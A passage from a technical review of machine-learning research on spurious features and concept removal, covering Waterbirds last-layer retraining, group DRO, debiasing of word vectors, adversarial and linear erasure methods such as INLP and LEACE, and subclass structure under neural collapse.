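Waterbirds networks usually start from pretrained weights, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from random weights on a simpler dataset called Dominoes. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half shows the core feature, which is harder to learn and is either a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on which of the three versions of the dataset is used. In training, the core feature always matches the label, while the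 digit on top matches it in 95%, 99% or 100% of images.

Blanking out the top half is not a fully reliable test. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may still treat the empty space as evidence of a 1. Retraining the last layer on balanced images avoids this problem.

At 95% and 99% correlation, the retrained layer decoded all three core features almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100% correlation, the original networks scored 0% in their worst group. The retrained layer still distinguished 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but not cars from trucks.

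However, high accuracy does not always mean that the network learned the core feature in training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained another set of networks on the top halves alone, then retrained the last layer to classify the bottom halves. These networks had never seen the core feature before retraining, yet they scored 92.5% on 7 and 9, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. At 100% correlation, the networks trained on whole images clearly beat these scores only on 7 and 9, where they reached about 99%. For clothing, features learned from 0s and 1s were enough to explain the result.

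### Ordinary training and group DRO

Low worst-group accuracy has led researchers to develop special training methods. Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced Waterbirds, proposed group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. In the version that Izmailov and colleagues used, training minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on g + C / √n_g),

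where n_g is the number of training images in the group. The second term gives small groups extra weight, and the researcher chooses its strength, C. The method needs to know which group each training image belongs to.

Group DRO could work by producing a better representation of the bird or by giving the existing one more weight. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layer of networks trained with ordinary training and with group DRO. On Waterbirds, retraining changed worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ordinary training and from 90.6% to 90% for group DRO. On CelebA, it changed from 44.0% to 89.4% for ordinary training and from 90.6% to 91.1% for group DRO.

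The researchers conclude that group DRO mainly improves the last layer. The group DRO results above come from networks they stopped training early, when worst-group accuracy on validation images was highest. With longer training on Waterbirds, accuracy fell to 68.5%. Retraining the last layer restored it to 88.2%, so the representation had kept most of the information about the bird even though the network's predictions had worsened.

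Sometimes the main obstacle lies in the layers before the last one. ImageNet networks often classify by texture when an object's shape and texture conflict, and the ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues tested followed shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining only its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer only reweights the existing features, so reweighting could achieve only part of the change.

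### Decoding the background

Izmailov and colleagues also used the procedure to decode the spurious feature, the background. They kept the frozen representations and balanced images but trained the new layer to predict land or water instead of the kind of bird. For ResNet-50 networks trained on Waterbirds without randomly altering the images, worst-group accuracy on this task was 91.4%, so the background was about as decodable as the bird.

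These networks show that a model can behave robustly while still encoding the spurious feature. Retraining the last layer raises worst-group accuracy for the bird by more than 20 points, and the background remains just as decodable.

This argument does not show what happens under group DRO, which changes every layer. Izmailov and colleagues do not compare how well the background can be decoded after group DRO and after ordinary training. Group DRO might weaken the representation of the background as well as reweight it, and the similar scores for the bird would not show it.

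Training on Waterbirds had no consistent effect on how well the background could be decoded. On CelebA, gender became less decodable in many networks. In MultiNLI, a language model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never", which often accompany contradictions. Training BERT on this task, by contrast, raised the accuracy of decoding that feature from 69.9% to 83.6%.

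### Why the spurious feature persists

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how a network retains a spurious feature it no longer needs. They trained small networks on strings of 1s and −1s. In one experiment, the core feature was the product of ten entries and the spurious feature was the product of four others. The two features agreed in 90% of the training examples.

The networks learned the simpler spurious feature first, then learned the core feature with a largely separate set of neurons. The spurious feature remained decodable, but when the two features agreed in only about 60% of examples, the spurious feature gradually faded. Retraining the last layer on balanced data worked by lowering the weights on the "spurious" neurons relative to the others.

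A simplified model in the paper helps to explain this. As before, let the class y and the spurious feature s each be +1 or −1. The network's score is γ_c y + γ_s s, where γ_c and γ_s are the strengths of the two features. If the features agree in a share λ of the training examples, the average loss is

L = −λ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s),

where φ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts a score into a probability.

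In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in a fraction λ = 0.95 of training images. Suppose the network has learned to recognise birds moderately well, so that the bird adds γ_c = 1 to the score for the correct class. The background adds γ_s to that score when it matches the bird and subtracts γ_s when it doesn't, and the loss is lowest when γ_s is about 2.17. For a waterbird on land, the score is then 1 − 2.17 = −1.17, so the network gives the wrong answer even though it represents the bird. If the background is grey, the score is 1 and the answer is right. On balanced data, λ is 0.5 and the best γ_s is 0, which is why retraining the last layer on such data succeeds.

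As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls towards 1.47, not zero. A network that classifies every training image correctly can therefore still give weight to the background, because this makes it more confident on the 95% of images where the two features agree. Real networks are more complicated than this model, which assumes that each feature contributes equally strongly to every image.

### The head start from pretraining

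Most of the information the last layer needs to classify Waterbirds images comes from ImageNet pretraining, so Waterbirds is weaker evidence than it first appears that ordinary training produces good representations of core features. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 without training the rest of the network on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. When they trained the network on Waterbirds before fitting the new last layer, it was 92.9%.

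A larger network, ConvNext Large, scored 94% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after training on it. It had been pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a training method learns features.

When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random weights, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and retraining the last layer raised this only to 53.9%. The dataset may be too small for a network to learn about birds from scratch.

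Results on other datasets show more clearly that networks can learn core features from data that contains spurious correlations. On CelebA, retraining the last layer gave 85.0% for networks trained on the dataset from random weights, compared with 73.1% for networks trained only on ImageNet. On MultiNLI, training on the task raised BERT's score after last-layer retraining from 37.4% to 73.8%, where guessing among the three answers would give about 33%.

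### When training makes the bird harder to decode

Waterbirds also has unusually reliable labels. The bird always matches the label, while the background fails to match it in 5% of the training images. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) asked what happens when the core feature, here the bird, matches the label less reliably. They flipped labels so that up to 10% disagreed with the bird while 5% still disagreed with the background. They retrained each network's last layer both before and after the network had trained on Waterbirds, and tested both versions on correct labels.

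Training on Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 1.81 points with the original labels but reduced it by 5.5 points with 10% of labels wrong. Training was already harmful with 6% wrong, just above the noise in the background. On a version of Dominoes, the effect ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12.

Ye and colleagues explain this with a small linear network. The share of weight on the core feature that minimises the training loss is

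α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²),

where η_c² and η_s² are the variances of the noise in the core and spurious features. If the core feature has no noise, α is 1. If its noise variance is four times that of the spurious feature, α is only 0.2. The representation then contains a weak core signal, and a new last layer that amplifies it also amplifies the spurious feature.

Keeping some of the pretrained representation reduced the damage. Ye and colleagues froze a set of features extracted from the pretrained network without labels, then trained the rest as usual. With 10% of labels wrong, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training.

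These results help to reconcile the Waterbirds findings with the Trifeature experiments, in which training partly suppressed features that the network did not need. The two studies used different baselines, although Kirichenko and colleagues at one point call their findings contrary to those of Hermann and Lampinen. Hermann and Lampinen compared trained networks with untrained ones, while Kirichenko and colleagues compared decoding accuracy with the best achievable. Both findings can hold because a feature can become less decodable during training and still be decoded with high accuracy.

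The conditions also differed. In the Trifeature experiments where one feature suppressed another, both could predict the label perfectly, so once a network had learned one, learning the other would do little to improve its predictions. The same was true of Dominoes at 100% correlation, where decoding failed for cars and trucks. In the standard Waterbirds training set, a network that uses only the background gets 240 images wrong, so it can reduce its errors by using the bird. Pretraining has also taught it much of what it needs to use the bird.

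### Newer training methods and models

More recent work suggests that training choices can affect the representation as well as the last layer. Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Higher rates generally improved robustness to spurious correlations, and individual units in the representation responded more selectively to the class. They also increased class separation, defined as

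R² = 1 − (mean distance within classes / mean distance over all pairs).

This pattern appears on CelebA, with similar results reported on Waterbirds. A proposed explanation is that large steps quickly make the network very confident. Its mistakes on images with unusual combinations then produce very large losses, which push it away from the spurious feature.

This result need not contradict Izmailov and colleagues' finding that robust training methods hardly changed how well the core feature could be decoded, because the two papers measure different properties. As in the earlier worked example, shrinking the background signal could raise a distance-based score such as R² without changing what a linear probe can decode.

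Some newer vision models may not pick up the correlation in Waterbirds at all. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use the dataset to test sparse autoencoders, which split a representation into many separate concepts. They would train a probe on the correlated images, delete the concepts that contributed most to the correlation, and train the probe again. The score was

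(A_cleaned − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased),

where A_biased and A_cleaned are the probe's accuracies before and after the deletion, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced images.

They dropped the test because the models they studied, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did "not seem to catch the spurious correlation in the first place". If the biased probe is almost as accurate as the balanced one, the denominator is close to zero and the score is mostly noise. With accuracies of 95% and 96%, for instance, a one-point change in A_cleaned would move the score from 0 to 1.

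Dhimoila and colleagues give no accuracies for this observation and do not explain it, but it fits earlier results for large pretrained networks. The ConvNext Large network of Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.9% accuracy in its worst group even with ordinary training on Waterbirds and no retraining of the last layer. The observation does not imply that these models discard the background, because a probe trained on correlated images can rely on a strong enough bird signal while the background remains just as decodable.

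## Debiased word vectors: testing whether a feature was removed

Training on Waterbirds left the background easy to decode, but that training was not designed to remove it. Other researchers have tried to remove an unwanted feature from a representation. Several reported success on one measure, but a different test then recovered the feature.

The best-known example is gender in word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Word vectors also reflect stereotypes in the text. When researchers used vectors trained on Google News to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x", they got "homemaker".

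### Removing a gender direction

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the gender bias of a word w as its projection on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she":

bias(w) = w · (he − she).

All vectors have length 1. A positive value means the word is nearer to "he", and a negative value means it is nearer to "she". The debiasing method calculates a gender direction from ten pairs of gendered words. It then sets the component along that direction to zero for every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "brother". It also makes each neutral word equally close to both words in each of dozens of gendered pairs.

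Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained new vectors instead. They changed the training objective of GloVe, a standard method, to push gender information into the last number of each vector, so that users can discard that number.

Both groups measured bias as a word vector's projection onto the gender direction, and reduced it substantially without making the vectors less useful on standard tasks. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that this projection indicates bias but does not capture all of it. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to explicitly masculine ones, but it can still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

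Suppose, for example, that four of the numbers in each vector are +1 for stereotypically male words and −1 for stereotypically female ones, and only the first of the four lies along the gender direction. If a male and a female word differ in nothing else, the distance between them is 4. Setting the first number to zero reduces the distance only to √12, or about 3.46, and each of the other three numbers still separates the two words.

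### Finding gender again

Gonen and Goldberg labelled words as male or female by their bias in the original vectors, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They then tested whether the debiased vectors still reflected those labels.

One test used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters without seeing any labels, to split the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters, and measured how well the clusters matched the male and female labels. A second test used a non-linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel, trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested on the other 4,000. A third measured the correlation between each word's original bias and the share of its nearest neighbours that had the same kind of bias.

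| Test | Bolukbasi: before | Bolukbasi: after | Zhao: before | Zhao: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Non-linear classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours' bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

Chance is 50% in the first two rows. For the Zhao vectors, "before" means ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. In Gonen and Goldberg's t-SNE plots of the 1,000 words, the male and female words stayed largely apart after debiasing. Men's and women's names also kept statistically significant associations with career and family words, and with science and arts words.

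The labels make the tests somewhat easier to pass. The most male-biased words include "rookie" and "journeyman", and the most female-biased include "breastfeeding" and "mums", so the clusters may partly separate sport from family life. Removing that distinction from the vectors would also remove some of the words' meaning. The results still show that the association with gender was easy to recover. Gonen and Goldberg are concerned that a program for screening job applicants could learn to favour men from some male-associated words, then apply the same preference to other such words.

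### Adversarial training and overlapping plots

A fixed gender direction covers only what its designers thought to include. Adversarial training instead uses a classifier, the adversary, to search for the unwanted feature while the network is learning. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) used it for domain adaptation, in which a network learns from labelled examples in one domain and must work on unlabelled examples from another. Here the unwanted feature is the domain. In one experiment, the labelled images were plain handwritten digits and the unlabelled ones were digits blended into colour photographs.

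Their network has an encoder, which computes the representation, a label predictor and an adversary that predicts the domain. The adversary's training minimises its own loss, L_domain. The encoder's training minimises

L_label − λ L_domain,

where L_label is the label predictor's loss and λ sets the strength of the adversarial part. The encoder therefore learns a representation that helps the label predictor and hinders the adversary. To train all the parts together, Ganin and colleagues placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation on unchanged, but reverses the sign of the training signal that comes back.

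Adversarial training raised accuracy on the blended digits from 52.3% to 76.7%, compared with 96.0% for a network trained on labelled images of that kind. In t-SNE plots of the representation, coloured by domain, the two domains overlapped much more after adversarial training. Ganin and colleagues reported that adaptation tended to be more successful when the overlap was greater.

The gain in accuracy is direct evidence of better transfer, the method's purpose. The plots are weak evidence that domain information was removed, because points can overlap in two dimensions while remaining separable by a probe in the full representation. Ganin and colleagues applied a stricter test to their smaller networks for product reviews. They trained new linear classifiers to distinguish the domains and converted the lowest held-out error ε into a distance, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 at chance and 2 for perfect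 classification. Adversarial training lowered this distance, so the domain became harder to decode with a linear probe.

Researchers still use overlap in plots as evidence. *Machine learning the gap between real and simulated nebulae* (2024) presents t-SNE plots as "a tangible demonstration" that adversarial training helped align simulated and observed nebulae.

### Training a fresh classifier

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested adversarial removal by trying to recover the attributes from the finished representation. They trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, and trained an adversary to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age. The race labels came from an automatic method based on location and wording, so they partly reflect dialect.

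After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the same attribute. It had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and test tweets. Both the task labels and the attributes were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%. The table gives the attacker's accuracy.

| Task | Attribute | Encoder trained without adversary | Encoder trained with adversary |
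|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy was within four points of 50% in every case. For race in the sentiment task, it was 49.0%, seven points below the attacker's. On tweets not used to train the encoder or the adversary, the attacker's accuracy was higher, at 59.7%.

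An adversary's chance-level accuracy proves little, because it describes one classifier at one moment, and the encoder was being trained to defeat that particular classifier. Suppose the representation is a single number equal to the attribute, +1 or −1, and the adversary has learned to read its sign. The encoder can reverse the sign, then reverse it again once the adversary adapts. The adversary's average accuracy could stay near 50%, even though a new classifier trained after the encoder is frozen would score 100%. Real encoders change more gradually, but the same problem arises whenever the adversary is not the best possible classifier for the current representation.

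Overfitting does not explain the gap. If the encoder had removed the attribute only from its training tweets, an attacker trained and tested on those tweets should have scored about 50%. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on nine tenths of those tweets and tested them on the rest, and the attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%.

Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but the network could no longer learn the task with ten. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none prevented recovery completely. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that researchers should always check an adversary's score with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

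### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, avoid the moving target by editing representations after training. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the unwanted feature.
2. Remove the component of every representation along w, by replacing x with x − w(w · x) / (w · w). The classifier's weighted sum is now zero for every input.
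3. Train a new classifier on the edited representations and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common value.

They applied 35 rounds to GloVe vectors and repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests, adding a small neural network as a probe.

| Test for gender | Before INLP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier accuracy | 100% | 49.3% |
| Agreement of k-means clusters with gender | 100% | 0.31% |
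| The same, after t-SNE | 83.88% | 0.44% |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours' bias | 0.852 | 0.734 |
| Accuracy of a network with one hidden layer | not reported | 85.0% |

The V-measure scores the agreement between the clusters and gender, and is zero when they are unrelated. The network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, even though the k-means and t-SNE results suggested that gender had been removed. An RBF-kernel SVM, the kind of classifier that had recovered gender after the earlier methods were applied, performed at chance. The failure of one non-linear probe is therefore poor evidence that all non-linear probes would fail.

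The iterative search found more gender information than people had found by hand. After ten rounds of INLP, a linear classifier scored 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions based on hand-picked pairs such as "woman" and "man".

### Equal means and linear probes

INLP removes whichever directions its classifiers find, so it can take many rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) instead removed the single direction between the mean male and mean female vectors. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less.

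Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why removing one direction can be enough to stop linear predictors from recovering a feature. The mean representation is the same for every value of the feature if and only if no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess under any convex loss function, including the one that logistic regression minimises.

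If all the groups have the same mean, no linear predictor can have a lower average convex loss than the best constant guess. This is because convexity makes a linear predictor's average loss on each group at least its loss at the group's mean, and the predictor gives the same output for every group when the means coincide. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear predictor has a lower logistic loss than any constant.

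LEACE is the smallest edit of this kind: among all linear edits that make the means equal, it moves the points least in mean squared distance. For a feature with two values, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ],

where δ is the difference between the two group means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. Each point slides along δ by an amount that takes account of correlations between the numbers in the representation.

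Removing a feature is a better test of whether a network relies on it when the edit is smaller. If deleting the feature changes the network's output, the network may have relied on it, but only if the deletion left everything else intact. INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds to remove part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions for the same task. Belrose and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that does more damage to other information. Removing random directions had no measurable effect.

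A non-linear probe can still recover a feature when the class means are equal. Suppose a representation is 0 for land and either 1 or −1, equally often, for water. Both means are 0, so logistic regression does no better than chance, but the absolute value identifies the background perfectly. Even a linear rule can beat chance if someone chooses its cut-off directly. For example, predicting water above 0.5 is right 75% of the time when land and water are equally common. This is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss. Belrose and colleagues prove that the means are equal only for the data used to calculate the edit, so the means of new data may differ slightly.

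### Removing what non-linear probes can find

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general method can prevent every non-linear probe from detecting a feature without damaging the rest of the representation, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the feature in encrypted form, and no practical probe would find it.

Recent methods have nevertheless come much closer to removing a feature completely. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) reduce HSIC, a measure of dependence that compares the similarities between representations with the similarities between feature values. With suitable similarity functions, HSIC is zero only if the representations and the feature are independent. They tried to predict the feature from the edited representations with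 several non-linear classifiers and reported the accuracy of the best one. On BERT representations fine-tuned for the task, that accuracy was 12 to 14 points above chance with the best earlier method, depending on the dataset, and close to chance with their own.

When Akbari and colleagues used the task labels during removal, they could erase race from tweets with little loss of accuracy in predicting sentiment or mentions. Without those labels, the loss was greater, and it grew as race and sentiment became more strongly correlated in the sample. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a simpler trade-off. Its method keeps only a chosen number of dimensions, and the fewer it kept, the harder it was to recover gender from GloVe vectors.

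Claims of non-linear removal still depend on which probes researchers have tried. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used a five-layer neural network as its main probe, then tested the same representations with three other kinds. For race in the mention task, a four-layer network scored 52.9%, an RBF-kernel SVM 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for guessing the most common value. Testing with only the four-layer network would have underestimated how much information about race remained. For gender in short biographies, all three were within about three points of the 53.7% baseline, and they still predicted the person's profession with at least 73% accuracy.

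### When the class and the feature are correlated

Another difficulty arises when the feature is correlated with the class. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a representation can then meet the equal-means condition both overall and within each class only if it loses all linear information about the class.

Suppose the means are equal within each class, so that waterbirds have the mean m₁ on either background and landbirds have the mean m₀. The mean over all pictures with water and the mean over all pictures with land are then both mixtures of m₁ and m₀. If waterbirds are more common on water, the proportions differ, so the two mixtures can be equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case a linear probe cannot decode the class.

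LEACE equalises the overall means, so it can leave the feature decodable within each class. Take the representation (y, s), with the bird y and the background s each +1 or −1 as before. If the classes are equally common and the background matches the bird in 95% of pictures, LEACE turns this into (y − 0.9s, 0). The first number takes these values:

| Group | Value after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.1 |
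| Waterbird on land | 1.9 |
| Landbird on land | −0.1 |
| Landbird on water | −1.9 |

The mean is 0 for both water and land backgrounds, so a logistic regression probe for the background does no better than chance. Among waterbirds, however, the background is as easy to decode as before. The class signal is also weaker, because most waterbirds now differ from most landbirds by only 0.2 instead of 2.

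He and colleagues propose a variant that equalises the means within each class instead. In this example, the variant would leave only y, so an observer could guess the background only from the kind of bird. Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier taken a step in this direction by training each INLP classifier on examples from a single class.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on representations of celebrity photographs from four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes. In all four models, probes could still decode the erased attribute within classes, and a probe that ignored the class became more misleading as the correlation between the paired attributes grew. They also tested chest X-rays, where the class was a collapsed lung and the unwanted feature was a chest tube, which is used to treat it. After LEACE, probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A probe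 that ignored the diagnosis did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which might wrongly suggest that no information about the tube remained.

### Removing the background from image representations

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried to remove information about the background from representations of Waterbirds images. This was not straightforward, even though they knew the background of every training image and had a mask showing which pixels belonged to the bird.

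They began by deleting individual units. They estimated how strongly each unit in a pretrained network responded to bird pixels and to background pixels, then kept only the units that responded most to the bird. They trained a linear classifier on the remaining units, using the original unbalanced training images. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.2% with all 2,048 units to 67.7% with the best 100. With DINOv2, a newer model trained without labels, deleting units made the classifier worse, probably because most of its units respond to both bird and background.

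A feature spread over many units may still lie along a few directions. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore trained a linear network to split the representation into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. They penalised dependence between the first two parts, again using HSIC. They also repeated images from the rare groups until all four groups were equally common. Otherwise, the bird and background would be correlated, and the penalty would make it harder to keep both.

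With ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the bird part alone had a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%. Keeping only the 20 directions in which that part varied most raised this to 81.7%, close to the 82.9% that Darbinyan and colleagues estimated was the best a linear classifier could achieve when trained in the same way on balanced backgrounds. These scores show that new classifiers relied less on the background, but not that background information was removed, because the researchers did not report how well a fresh probe could decode the background from the bird part.

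## Coarse CIFAR-10: subclasses inside collapsed classes

Methods such as LEACE remove one chosen feature from a representation after training. Ordinary training sometimes appears to remove everything except the class. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers after the classifiers had stopped making errors on the training images. They found that, in the last layer before the output, the representations of each class moved closer together until they almost coincided with their mean, and they called this neural collapse.

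The representations of a collapsed class seem unable to encode a spurious feature. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) tested this by hiding some of the class distinctions in a dataset from the network and then looking for them in its collapsed representations.

### How NC1 measures collapse

Neural collapse has four parts. Besides the shrinking of each class, the class means become equally far apart, the weights of the final layer align with those means, and the network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. NC1 measures the first part. It uses two covariance matrices:

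Σ_W = average over all images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ

Here h is an image's representation, μ_c is the mean of its class and μ is the overall mean, with classes of equal size. Σ_W describes the spread within classes and Σ_B the spread between class means. With C classes,

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and † is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B only along the directions in which the class means differ. In each of those directions, NC1 divides the variance within classes by the variance between them, then adds up the results and divides by C.

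Suppose the representation is a single number and two classes have means of 1 and −1, so Σ_B is 1. If the standard deviation within each class is 0.5, Σ_W is 0.25 and NC1 is 0.125. If the standard deviation falls to 0.05, NC1 falls to 0.00125. If NC1 were exactly zero, every image in a class would have the same representation, and a probe could decode only the class.

Theory also suggested that only the labels matter. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews the unconstrained features model, which treats each image's last-layer representation as numbers that training can set freely. Under various conditions, full collapse is optimal. But the model leaves out the images, so it cannot predict any effect of their content.

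### Ten classes under five labels

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. Yang and colleagues merged the classes in pairs to make Coarse CIFAR-10, which has five labels: airplane or dog, automobile or frog, bird or horse, cat or ship, and deer or truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on these labels for 350 passes through the data. The network never received a label that distinguished cats from ships. NC1 for the five merged classes fell close to zero.

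They then calculated a class distance matrix for the ten original classes. Each entry is the mean squared distance between the representations of two classes:

D_ij = average of ‖h − h′‖² over images h in class i and h′ in class j.

The representations reflected both the labels and the content of the images. Cats would be as close to ships as to other cats if only the labels mattered, and close to other cats but far from ships if only the content did. Early in training, images drew closer to others of the same original class. The merged pairs of classes came together later, but even after the training error had reached zero, cats remained closer to other cats than to ships.

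The t-SNE plots made this easier to see. Yang and colleagues plotted one merged class at a time and coloured the points by original class. Each plot showed two well-separated groups that matched the original classes, which the near-zero NC1 did not show. The researchers trained the network for 1,000 passes to see whether the groups would merge, but they were still separate.

To measure how much information about the original classes remained, they used clustering followed by probing:

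1. Reduce the training images' representations to two dimensions with t-SNE.
2. Use k-means to split each merged class into two clusters, which gives ten in total.
3. Use the clusters as labels to train a linear probe on the full representations.
4. Test the probe on the CIFAR-10 test images with their ten true classes. The clusters have no names, so try each way of matching them to classes and report the highest accuracy.

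The probe was over 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the representation had encoded only the merged class, the probe would have scored about 50%, and choosing the best matching would have added little.

In this procedure, t-SNE only supplied the labels for the probe, which worked on the full representations. Although t-SNE can create false clusters, an arbitrary division of the plot would not have matched the true classes of new images. The experiment does not show that k-means would have found the same groups without t-SNE, and the researchers had to specify the number of groups.

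The result also covers more than the test images, because the clusters in Yang and colleagues' procedure came from the training images, which had collapsed. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not extend to test images, so a probe's success on test images alone would be little evidence about collapsed representations.

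### Why a tiny NC1 can hide subclasses

NC1 compares the spread within a class with the distance between classes. Whether a probe can distinguish cats from ships depends on the size of the gap between those two subclasses relative to the spread within each. The gap and the spread can shrink together.

Suppose again that the representation is a single number and two merged classes have means of 1 and −1. Each merged class consists of two equally large subclasses with normally distributed values. Yang and colleagues used the table's distance ratio on simulated data. It divides the mean squared distance between points in different subclasses of the same merged class by the mean squared distance between points in the same subclass, and is 1 when there is no subclass structure. The last column gives the best probe's accuracy at telling the two subclasses apart.

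| Gap between subclasses | Standard deviation within subclass | NC1 | Distance ratio | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.00625 | 9 | 97.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.00006 | 9 | 97.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0013 | 1.08 | 57.9% |

Between the first row and the second, every distance within a merged class becomes ten times smaller. NC1 falls by a factor of 100, but the subclasses are as easy to distinguish as before. In the third row, NC1 is higher than in the second, although the subclasses have almost merged.

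NC1 can also miss large variation within classes. Xu and Liu (2023) point out in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* that NC1 does not measure spread at right angles to the differences between class means. The earlier example (y, 3s), where the bird y and the background s are each +1 or −1, is an extreme case. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, which does not vary within classes, so NC1 is exactly zero even though changing the background moves a point three times as far as changing the bird.

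This matters in practice because five class means can differ along at most four directions, while the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions. Xu and Liu trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet and split the spread within classes into two parts. The part along the differences between class means fell steadily, but the part at right angles to them kept growing. They also prove that, when a layer has more dimensions than there are classes, the spread within classes can be arbitrarily large without changing the loss, because the final layer can give it zero weight.

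Xu and Liu's other objections concern NC1's reliability. Dividing by very small variances between class means can make it unstable, and it can change under transformations that do not affect what a linear probe can decode. They propose the variability collapse index,

VCI = 1 − Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B) / rank(Σ_B),

where Σ_T is the covariance of all the representations together. It is more stable, and it is zero when a linear probe can predict the class perfectly. It is therefore also zero for (y, 3s), and would not reveal the background. A simpler measure from Hui and colleagues divides the total squared distance from class means by the total squared distance between those means and the overall mean. In this example it is 9.

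### When subclasses mix

The merged pairs in Coarse CIFAR-10 have little in common, so they are easy to separate. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, using its 20 official groups of five similar classes as labels. Only some of the subclasses were separate in the t-SNE plots. Bicycles and motorcycles mixed with each other but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs mixed with lobsters. When they put the same 100 classes into 20 random groups, the subclasses separated much better.

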